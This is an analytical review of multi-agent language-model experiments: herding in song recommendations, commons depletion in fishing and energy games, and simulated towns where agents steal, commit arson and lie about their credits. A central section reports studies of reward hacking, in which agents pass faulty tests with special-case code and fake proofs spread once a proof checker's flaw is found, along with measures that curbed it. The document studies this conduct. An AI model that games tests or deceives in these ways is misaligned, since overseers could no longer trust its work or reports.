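Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 agents on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

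Each model ran in 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents could not see what others had recommended. Eight worlds of 720 agents displayed a running count of recommendations beside each song title but listed the songs in random order. Another eight also displayed the counts but listed the most recommended songs first. Agents acted one at a time, so in these 16 worlds each recommendation changed the counts the next agent saw.

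To measure how far the counts pulled a population from its independent judgement, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the world without them, *q*ᵢ:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*D* is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. *D* averaged about nine times the human figure when the list was in random order and about four times when popular songs came first. Models differed widely. With popular songs first, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B was at more than eight times that level. Models that reason before answering generally drifted less than those that don't, and so did models with higher scores on a general capability index.

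The worlds also differed from one another when agents saw counts. Without counts, two groups of 720 agents on the same model produced almost the same chart. With counts, the charts from non-reasoning models differed more than twice as much as those in the human experiment. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the later chart better than the songs' independent popularity did.

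People's charts tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices in the second half matched independent popularity better than those in the first half. When songs were listed in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The agents' charts showed no consistent recovery, and when popular songs were listed first, the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that recovery might require more than 720 agents.

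The comparison between agents and people is loose because human participants heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, while agents read lyrics and had to sample exactly four. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much stronger because the songs and instructions were otherwise the same.

All the worlds with counts had 720 agents, so the experiment does not test population size. It does show why the naming game's results may not apply to every large population. Agents in that game remember only their last five encounters, and many make their early choices independently. In the song worlds, the first few recommendations stay in the count permanently, and every later agent sees them. Adding agents to the end of the queue does not remove the influence of chance in those first recommendations, so a very large population could still be unpredictable.

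Hiding the counts worked best, bringing the differences between worlds close to zero for every model. But when other agents know something useful, hiding their choices discards that information. This drawback could not appear in this task because no song was the correct answer. Hashemi and colleagues cite tests on 23 models in which measures that helped agents resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to right ones.

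Random ordering helped less. For 12 of the 13 models, the charts drifted further when popular songs came first, but even with random order they drifted much more than people's charts did. Letting each agent sample 12 songs instead of four reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.7 did not help the non-reasoning models.

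### How cheating spreads

A group that picks the wrong letter or song does little damage. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could break an explicit rule by reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study had 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and predictions Vaid fixed in advance, with 20,111 agents in total. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

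Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent typically added a line that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

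Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which the software marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

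Vaid interprets this as social influence, with the accepted cheat showing agents what the group tolerates. Social influence is probably part of the explanation, but much of the effect occurs without a group. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Telling lone agents in a single sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without seeing an example. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and the example also showed them a method that worked.

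Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

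The cause is known less precisely than the 44 and 2 per cent figures suggest, since anything that made cheating easier in one part of a network would also have given agents there more cheating neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence of cause. The task clearly also mattered, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Team size by itself had no visible effect on cheating. With an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. A larger team still has more chances to produce a first cheat, or a first error, but how far the cheat spreads depends on how many agents see it.

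A case at Google DeepMind suggests how quickly agents can converge when they can all see it happening. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining conjectures in 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the cheating.

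### Rejections, reviewers and warnings

Vaid found that rejecting cheats does less to prevent further cheating than one would hope. An AI reviewer read the submissions and turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where it still showed other agents how to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated anyway.

Other measures varied widely. All the figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna unless the table gives another model.

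| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Header saying the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| Note admitting that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The same note (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| Honest agent's note in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| Honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
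| Two such warnings, in a separate experiment | 76% | 3% |

Warnings in the chat worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat carried no label. In the 256-agent networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those agents stayed silent.

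Replacing the agent with a new one also reduced the cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never gets the label. The experiments tested neither this nor deleting a rejected cheat from the record, which would remove both the apparent permission and the working example. Another option is to choose a model that refuses to cheat, but a model that refuses on one task may cheat on another. Vaid cites a different 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

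## Shared resources and free-riding among hundreds of agents

In the naming game, each agent scores best by matching its partner, so agents have no reason to work against one another. A shared stock of fish or energy, by contrast, gives every agent a reason to take more, even though the stock runs out if they all do. Most experiments in which language models share a resource have used groups of only four or five agents. They show how agents exhaust a resource, but not whether larger groups do so more often.

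### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, the software reveals every catch, and the agents discuss the results in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can therefore catch half the fish each month without shrinking the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. A full run lasts 12 months.

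Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic but describe sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in all three scenarios, with five runs for each combination of model and scenario. In 43 of the 45 combinations, the agents failed to sustain the resource for the full year in at least one run. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both in the fishery, sustained it in all five.

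Many groups emptied the lake in the first month, before the agents could talk. Discussion helped the groups that lasted longer. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22 per cent. The researchers also added a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to a group of four GPT-4 agents that had fished together for three months. The newcomer took a large first catch, then cut back after the others objected.

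The best-known remedy from this study is a sentence based on the question "What if everybody does that?" Each agent read that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival rose by four months on average, but agents given the amount no longer had to work out the sustainable catch. Silverio et al. (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that most of the improvement came from the number rather than the moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

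Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models. The same models passed and failed as before, though each had only three runs. They also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to clear it, keeping the arithmetic the same. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had all emptied the lake within two months, but they kept the house liveable for the full year. Payoffs alone therefore can't explain why the lake emptied.

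Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the weaker agent overfished in the first month but accepted a limit after the discussion, and the fish stock lasted all year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted the year in only one run in three. With three, it collapsed in the first month. The stronger agents could persuade the weaker ones only if some fish were left when the discussion began.

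The original failure rate is out of date. Silverio et al. found that a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, could sustain the resource. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

### An energy reserve with four users

Newer models can still exhaust a resource when they cannot talk to each other. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared electricity reserve. Each agent had surplus power by day but needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than that surplus at night, a shortfall of 11 kWh for the group. Agents could cover the shortfall by drawing on the reserve, cutting their demand or buying power from the grid. They were told to keep their own supply going and warned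 that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

The reserve holds up to *K* = 60 kWh and starts half full. If it contains *S*, it gains the following amount each day:

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

The gain is largest when the reserve is half full. With *r* at 0.611, the lowest rate tested, the reserve regains 9.2 kWh when it holds 30 kWh, 8.1 when it holds 20 and 5.1 when it holds 10. If the group keeps drawing 11 kWh, each withdrawal reduces the next day's gain, so the reserve shrinks faster and faster.

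Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only *r*. When the reserve could regain at least 11 kWh a day, agents on GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 almost always kept it at least half full. When it could regain at most 9.2 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the harm came in the second half of the 24 rounds, which accounted for more than 93 per cent of the power that agents had to buy from the grid.

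The initial gap was small. Before allowing for wear on the reserve, each agent could have closed it by giving up about 0.46 kWh per round, less than 5 per cent of its nighttime demand. The researchers also calculated that an ideal planner acting for the whole group would preserve the reserve, as would four ideal but purely self-interested users if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. At 90 per cent, the self-interested users would drain it, much as the models did.

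Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the failure. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the best refill level fell from 46 to 10 per cent. The researchers tested no other remedy. The study identifies an effect of scarcity, but it did not test the effect of group size because every group had four agents.

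### When more sophisticated agents do worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents competing for a resource that only a few can use at once, such as car charging points. In each round, each of seven agents either tries to use the resource or holds back. If no more agents try than the capacity *C*, those that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If too many try, the scores are reversed.

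The agents run on GPT-2 and other very small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They know neither the capacity nor the number of agents. Each model receives a list of recent demand figures and predicts the next number. From this prediction, the software calculates *q*, the model's probability that demand will stay within capacity. It then combines *q* with the agent's disposition *p* to get the chance that the agent tries:

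$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

An agent with *p* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared a simple baseline with populations that added different models, learning and a tendency to form groups with similar dispositions. The most sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the baseline when it had three places or fewer, and less often when it had four or more. The change came when capacity was about half the number of agents, and at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. In this game, capacity per agent mattered more than the number of agents.

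The result is weaker evidence about intelligence than the title implies. The baseline is a weighted coin toss that sets the chance of trying to *C*/*N*, so it uses two numbers that the other agents lack. A city that knows it has two chargers for seven cars could program such a coin, but the baseline differs from the other agents in information as well as intelligence.

The crossover at one half also follows largely from the design. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast, whatever it was, the expected number of agents trying would be 3.5. Johnson reports that average demand in the version with groups stayed around three or four, which is too many for two places but well within five. The coin toss adjusts to capacity, but by chance it still overloads two places in about 32 per cent of rounds and five places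 in about 36 per cent.

The group-forming mechanism is more informative because Johnson compared versions with and without it. Agents that learn from the same history can move together, which causes large swings in demand. Grouping usually split them into two opposing blocs of three, plus one lone agent, so fewer moved at once. With two places, this reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. When places were plentiful, it generally increased overload slightly.

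Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. When the resource had one place, the agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, but those that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. An agent that tries to use the resource can win only when there is no overload, which happened in 8.5 per cent of rounds, so nearly all of these wins came from staying away rather than from using the resource. Johnson also cites a separate experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which larger models did worse at the same game, which supports the paper's title more directly.

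### Strategies written before the game

Simulating large groups is expensive when a model has to choose every move. In the revised version of their study, Willis and colleagues avoid this by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The programs play one another, so a game among 256 players needs no further calls to a model.

Willis and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an online service with a usage limit that many people's AI assistants share. Each assistant serves its user best by sending many requests, but if they all do, the service slows down for everyone. Willis and colleagues also cite a real case in which AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

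The players are therefore programs rather than agents in the usual sense of a model running in a loop. A program can respond to earlier rounds, but the model that wrote it receives no information during the game and cannot revise the program.

Willis and colleagues had three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write game strategies as programs, at low reasoning effort. Half the prompts asked for a strategy with a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, or 9,216 in total. A game lasts 20 rounds, and the programs receive only the number of other players who cooperated, not their identities.

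Two typical programs from the public goods game show the difference. One of Claude's altruistic strategies contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others do. If fewer do, it still contributes some of the time. One of GPT's selfish strategies starts by contributing nothing. If fewer than half of the others contribute in two consecutive rounds, it never contributes again.

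### The three games

In the public goods game, *n* players share their doubled contributions equally. Willis and colleagues measure results by welfare efficiency, which is the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 1 the best. In this game, it equals the share of decisions in which a player contributed.

The collective risk game needs only half the players to contribute. If at least half do, disaster is averted and everyone receives 2 points. Players that don't contribute keep 1 point either way. With *c* contributors, each player receives

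$$2\cdot\mathbf{1}[c \ge n/2] \;+\; 1 \text{ if it did not contribute}$$

where the first term is 2 if the group reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The best total comes when exactly half contribute, because any further contribution is wasted. The worst comes when the group misses the threshold by one, because those players have paid for nothing.

In the common resource game, intensive players take twice as much as restrained ones. If *c* players show restraint, the amount left from a stock of *S* is

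$$S' = \frac{S\,c}{2n}$$

This remainder then grows, up to the maximum stock *k*:

$$S_{\text{next}} = \min\left(S' + 2S'\left(1-\frac{S'}{k}\right),\; k\right)$$

With four players and a full stock of 16, a restrained player takes 2 and an intensive player takes 4. One round can go in five ways:

| Intensive players | Total harvest | Left over | Stock next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
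| 1 | 10 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0, permanently |

Two intensive players leave a stock that still looks healthy, but if they carry on, it falls from 10 to 6.7 and then to 4.7. When the stock is low, the remainder roughly triples each round, so the stock can hold steady only if

$$\frac{3c}{2n} > 1$$

More than two-thirds of the players must therefore show restraint, whether the group has 4 players or 256.

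### What happens as the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues filled groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with different mixtures of the collective and selfish programs written by one model, and played 200 games with each mixture. The comparison between sizes is useful because the programs came from the same pool each time, so no model could respond to a larger group by writing more selfish programs.

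All three models did worse as the selfish share grew, though the decline came at different points. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the collective share fell to around 40 per cent. This fits their collective programs, which tend to contribute as long as a sizeable minority of the others do. GPT's groups came close to the worst possible score when most strategies were selfish. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, mainly because many of its selfish programs contribute in the first round.

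In the collective risk game, groups did best when about half the strategies were collective. Above that share, too many players contributed. Claude's groups needed about 40 per cent of strategies to be collective to do well, GPT's about 45 and Gemini's about 50. When most strategies were selfish, results got worse faster in larger groups.

The common resource game shows most clearly that success in a small group does not guarantee success in a large one. Gemini's strategies did well with four players in every mixture, but with 64 players, even groups made up entirely of its collective strategies reached a welfare efficiency of only 50 per cent. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies still did well with 256 players, so a large group can preserve the resource without communication.

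The instruction "collective" is also less reliable than it sounds. In the common resource game, all three models wrote programs for the word "collective" that were more like the selfish strategies than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### Imitation among 512 users

So far the mixture of strategies was fixed. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change the model and attitude they used after seeing how well others were doing. In each generation, the software sorts users into random groups of 4 or 64 until everyone has played four games. Each user then compares results with one other user. If their payoffs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are π*ᵢ* and π*ⱼ*, user *i* copies user *j* with probability

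$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

A user copies an equally successful peer half the time. The largest possible difference in payoffs raises this to only 73 per cent, so success has a mild effect on any one comparison, but the effect adds up over 2,000 generations. Small random changes keep every combination of model and attitude available. Users who switch draw a new strategy from the matching pool.

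The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23 per cent score in the collective risk game is no better than the 24 per cent that 64 players would score if none of them ever contributed. Contributing nothing scores above zero because the worst possible result is to miss the threshold by one. In the common resource game, a score of 15 per cent means that players harvested about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, compared with 10.5 times under the best possible management.

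Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to group selection, in which cooperative behaviour spreads because cooperative groups earn more than others. Suppose half of all users are collective. In groups of four, a collective user has three collective partners in about one game out of eight. If such groups do much better than mixed ones, other users see the high payoffs and copy the collective users. In groups of 64, the chance of having 63 collective partners is practically zero, so users almost never see how well a fully cooperative group does.

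A player in a small group also has more influence over the others. One extra contributor raises the cooperation rate that each other player sees by 33 percentage points in a group of four, but by less than 2 points in a group of 64. Many programs respond to this rate, so setting an example can benefit a player in the smaller group but makes almost no difference in the larger one.

Group selection only partly explains the results in the common resource game. In groups of four, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies manage the resource well in small groups, so welfare could rise without users becoming collective. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the collective share fell to 12 per cent while welfare rose to 94 per cent. The gap between group sizes remained in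 all three games, both in this test and when users were less sensitive or played more games per generation.

### How much of the size effect comes from the payoffs

In each game, individuals gain less from cooperating as the group grows. In the public goods game, a contributor's own return falls from 0.50 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64. Unlike Isaac and Walker, Willis and colleagues did not raise the multiplier to offset this, so their results cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of the falling return.

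Each player also has less influence in larger groups in the other two games, though this is less obvious. In the collective risk game, a contribution changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise miss the threshold by one. If the other players each tossed a coin to decide, this would happen in 38 per cent of rounds with 4 players and 10 per cent with 64. In the common resource game, one intensive player reduces a full stock by 16 per cent in the next round with 4 players, but by only 0.8 per cent with 64.

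Real shared resources often work this way. One assistant among thousands barely affects an online service, so its user has little reason to limit its use. This doesn't show that large groups make the agents confused or inherently less cooperative.

The fixed-mixture experiments give better evidence that group size matters in other ways, because no player in them switches to the strategy with the highest payoff. Gemini's collective strategies failed in large groups while Claude's and GPT's did not, even though all three faced the same payoffs, so the difference must come from how the programs respond to a larger group. Willis and colleagues did not identify the exact cause, and they analysed the programs' behaviour in detail only with four players.

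Larger groups can also be less efficient when agents lose nothing by helping each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compares groups of 10 and 20 agents in such a task. Most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents, but efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for o3-mini. The proposed explanation is that agents with more potential partners struggled to process requests and submit finished work in time. Willis and colleagues' programs cannot have this workload problem, because each one reads only a few numbers per round.

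### Remedies that remain untested

The games make cooperation harder than it might be in practice. Players are anonymous, so they can't reward a reliable partner or single out a greedy one. They also can't talk or change their strategies during a game. GovSim's agents had names, saw one another's catches and could negotiate, and their discussions reduced overuse. But a discussion among five agents is much easier to manage than one among 64, and Piatti and colleagues left larger groups to future work.

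The imitation model also assumes that users care only about payoffs and can switch models freely, which leaves out brand loyalty and the expense or effort of switching. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where the pressures lead and do not predict whether, or how quickly, a real population would get there.

Willis and colleagues suggest giving agents reputations, letting them communicate or limiting what they can do. Developers could also train models to favour outcomes that are good for the group, or add that aim to their default instructions. Willis and colleagues tested none of these, but other researchers have tried contracts, mediation and sanctions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a version of GovSim.

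Because the strategies are written as code, developers can already read them, test them in groups of different sizes and reject the dangerous ones before release. In the common resource game, developers would have found the weakness in Gemini's collective strategies by testing with 64 players, but not with four. This safeguard works only when a program makes the decisions. An agent that calls a model at every step has no complete strategy to inspect, and testing it with 64 players requires running all 64 agents.

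## Emergence World: five towns with the same rules and different fates

In the fishing and energy games, agents managed one resource for one or two dozen rounds. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI built a much more open setting, a simulated town where agents lived for 15 days. The agents had to keep themselves alive, and they could write their own laws and punch or rob one another. The researchers compared five such towns with ten agents each. In two of them every agent died, and in a third only three survived.

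### How an agent stays alive

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Its clock and weather match New York's, and its agents can read live news and search the internet. They act through more than 120 tools. About 30 of these, such as the tools for walking and writing in a diary, are always available, but many others work only in certain places. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall.

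Each agent has three kinds of memory: a dated record of events, a diary of its own summaries, and labels for its relationships with the other agents. Its name and role are the same in every town. Kade researches risk, and Flora plans how resources should flow. Anchor is the conflict mediator, although its instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict".

Agents need energy to survive, and it falls constantly. They restore it by going home and spending ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents present their achievements at a monument called Victory Arch, where their peers vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to one another or steal them.

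A proposal passes if 70 per cent of the agents support it. A separate language-model agent, invisible to the residents, then carries out the decision. This agent can amend the constitution, create a new resident or remove an existing one.

The tool descriptions for punching, stealing and arson call these acts illegal or criminal, but the software does not punish agents that commit them. Agents have a need called influence, and their prompt even encourages crime by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, just before a reminder that physical violence is criminal. Akkil and colleagues included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas.

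### Five outcomes

Four of the towns each ran on a single model. The fifth town was mixed, with two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The researchers chose cheaper models instead of each company's best because the runs were long.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favour | 32 |
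| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, with 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, with about 55% in favour | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | None | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few | 0 |

On their first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues interpret approval above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping, and the agents had been told not to vote for everything. However, the voting rule may have inflated the figure. The proposer counts as one vote in favour, and a proposal passes automatically after six more. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal. If voting closes as soon as a proposal passes, the remaining three agents cannot vote against it.

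In the Grok town, violence began within hours. An agent named Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor immediately punched back. Just over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The GPT-5-mini agents barely fought or cooperated. They submitted proposals but never voted on them.

Akkil and colleagues scored the towns on eleven "Agent World Indicators". Besides survival, crime and voting, these cover buildings visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, new tools and dishonesty. Several of them measure activity, which can be high even in a failing town. The mixed town came first for buildings visited, tools used and public posts, although seven of its agents died. These totals cover the whole run, including what those agents did before they died.

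The dishonesty indicator covers misconduct that the crime count misses. The Claude agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions, at 18. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it had some. Another 11 false statements came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread misinformation to study how others reacted. A lie told to five agents counts five times, so Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 statements came from about six episodes. None occurred before the tenth day, so a one-week run would have recorded no dishonesty in the Claude town.

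### Did violence kill the towns?

Much of the news coverage presented the crimes and deaths as one story. An IFLScience headline described Grok's violent crime spree before its society collapsed. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, also reported Grok's crimes and its extinction together. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, wrote that the agents "descended into violence, death and theft".

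Judging by the table, violence doesn't easily explain why some towns died out. The town with the most crime lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town died out after only two crimes. Grok's town had 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's had 683 in 15 days, so both averaged about 46 a day.

The timing of the crimes doesn't support the popular explanation either. The Grok town's crimes came early, while the Gemini town's increased over time, yet all the Gemini agents survived. A language model that classified offences in the logs day by day recorded 315 on the Grok town's first four dates and 310 on the Gemini town's last four, although it also counted attempts and mentions of crimes.

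Desmarais reported that agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so a punch could not kill an agent directly. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the released logs to rebuild the town and concluded that the deaths appear to come from lack of energy, not crime. Some agents died with credits left because they had stopped recharging. In the Grok town, an agent named Mira announced that it was dying and begged for one more credit while it still held about 15, but it never recharged.

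The rebuilt town also makes it possible to estimate how long an agent can neglect its energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made time-based rules run five times faster. In their version, energy fell from full to empty in 6 hours, and an agent died after 10 hours at zero. At the original speed, an agent that never recharged would last

$$5 \times (6 + 10) = 80 \text{ hours}$$

or 3.3 days, not much less than the Grok town's four. If each of the three starting credits bought a full recharge as soon as energy reached zero, the agent would last about seven days, which is roughly when the GPT-5-mini town ended. This is only a rough estimate, because the rebuilt town's rules include some assumptions. However, *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, a consultant's blog post, gives a similar limit of 48 hours at zero energy, compared with 50 in this calculation.

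The same clock could explain why the collapses looked sudden. If ten agents start with equal energy and credits, run on the same model and forget to recharge, they will die at around the same time even if they never meet. In their blog post about the experiment, Akkil and colleagues instead describe "tipping points" at which coordination either emerges or breaks down completely.

Crime could still have contributed to some deaths indirectly. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and a fire closes a building for four hours, which could keep an agent from recharging at home. Fighting also uses up turns. Agents that died with credits left were not too poor to recharge, but theft could still have caused other deaths. Comparing each dead agent's balance with recent thefts in the logs would help settle this.

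At least one agent died because its town voted to remove it. In the mixed town, the agents Mira and Flora labelled each other romantic partners and, according to ThePrint, set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower. In response, other agents drafted an "agent removal act", and the town voted under it to remove Mira. Mira also voted in favour.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that criminals gained nothing of value from crime, that influence had no effect, and that nobody enforced crime reports. The first finding is surprising for theft, since credits pay for energy and the ledger confirms at least one theft of five credits. It makes more sense for punching and arson, which could at most raise an influence score that did nothing. These towns therefore differ from the fishery, where agents benefited from taking more than their fair share.

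This also casts doubt on Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. According to the article, the researchers think agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That could fit the Gemini town, where crime kept growing, but the Grok agents were fighting within hours.

### Collapse, dysfunction and shared hallucination

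Akkil and colleagues labeled each town by its final condition. They define a town as collapsed if the number of its original agents still operating falls below half before the 15 days end. Three towns meet this criterion, but the researchers applied the label only to Grok's. They called the mixed town "complex" and the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunctional", although their definition of "dysfunctional" requires an intact population. Using "collapse" only for the Grok town makes collapse seem more closely connected to violence than it was.

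The Gemini town's label was "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". A shared hallucination is an elaborate story that agents accept from one another and keep adding to, although it does not match the recorded state of their world.

The clearest example comes from the mixed town, where the survivors proposed creating a new resident called Lux v1.07 after most of the town's agents had died. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing. They adopted a welcome protocol, and Kade and another agent, Lovely, published a letter to the newcomer. Unlike the imaginary bagel in Project Sid, this false information came from an official record, so the agents had some reason to believe it. However, the list of residents would have shown that Lux did not exist.

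The evidence of shared hallucination in the Gemini town is weaker, because the label depends on the researchers' interpretation of the run. When they checked 16 statements that a language model had flagged as deceptive, they confirmed five of the flags, rejected three and could not verify the other eight. Some of the wrongly flagged statements were true reports of thefts and fires, which the model had mistaken for inventions.

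If collapse means a lasting loss of something the population needs, the Gemini town is a borderline case. It kept all its members and continued to pass laws, but its bans on theft and arson had little effect. The bans may never have worked well, so the town may not have lost any protection it once had.

### Claude agents among other models

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety is a property of a whole population, not only of a single model. They use the term "normative drift" for a change in an agent's conduct caused by the norms of the agents around it. In their main example, Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one.

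The logs show a much smaller change than this suggests. Lovely, one of the two Claude agents, committed no crimes. Kade, the other, committed three, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

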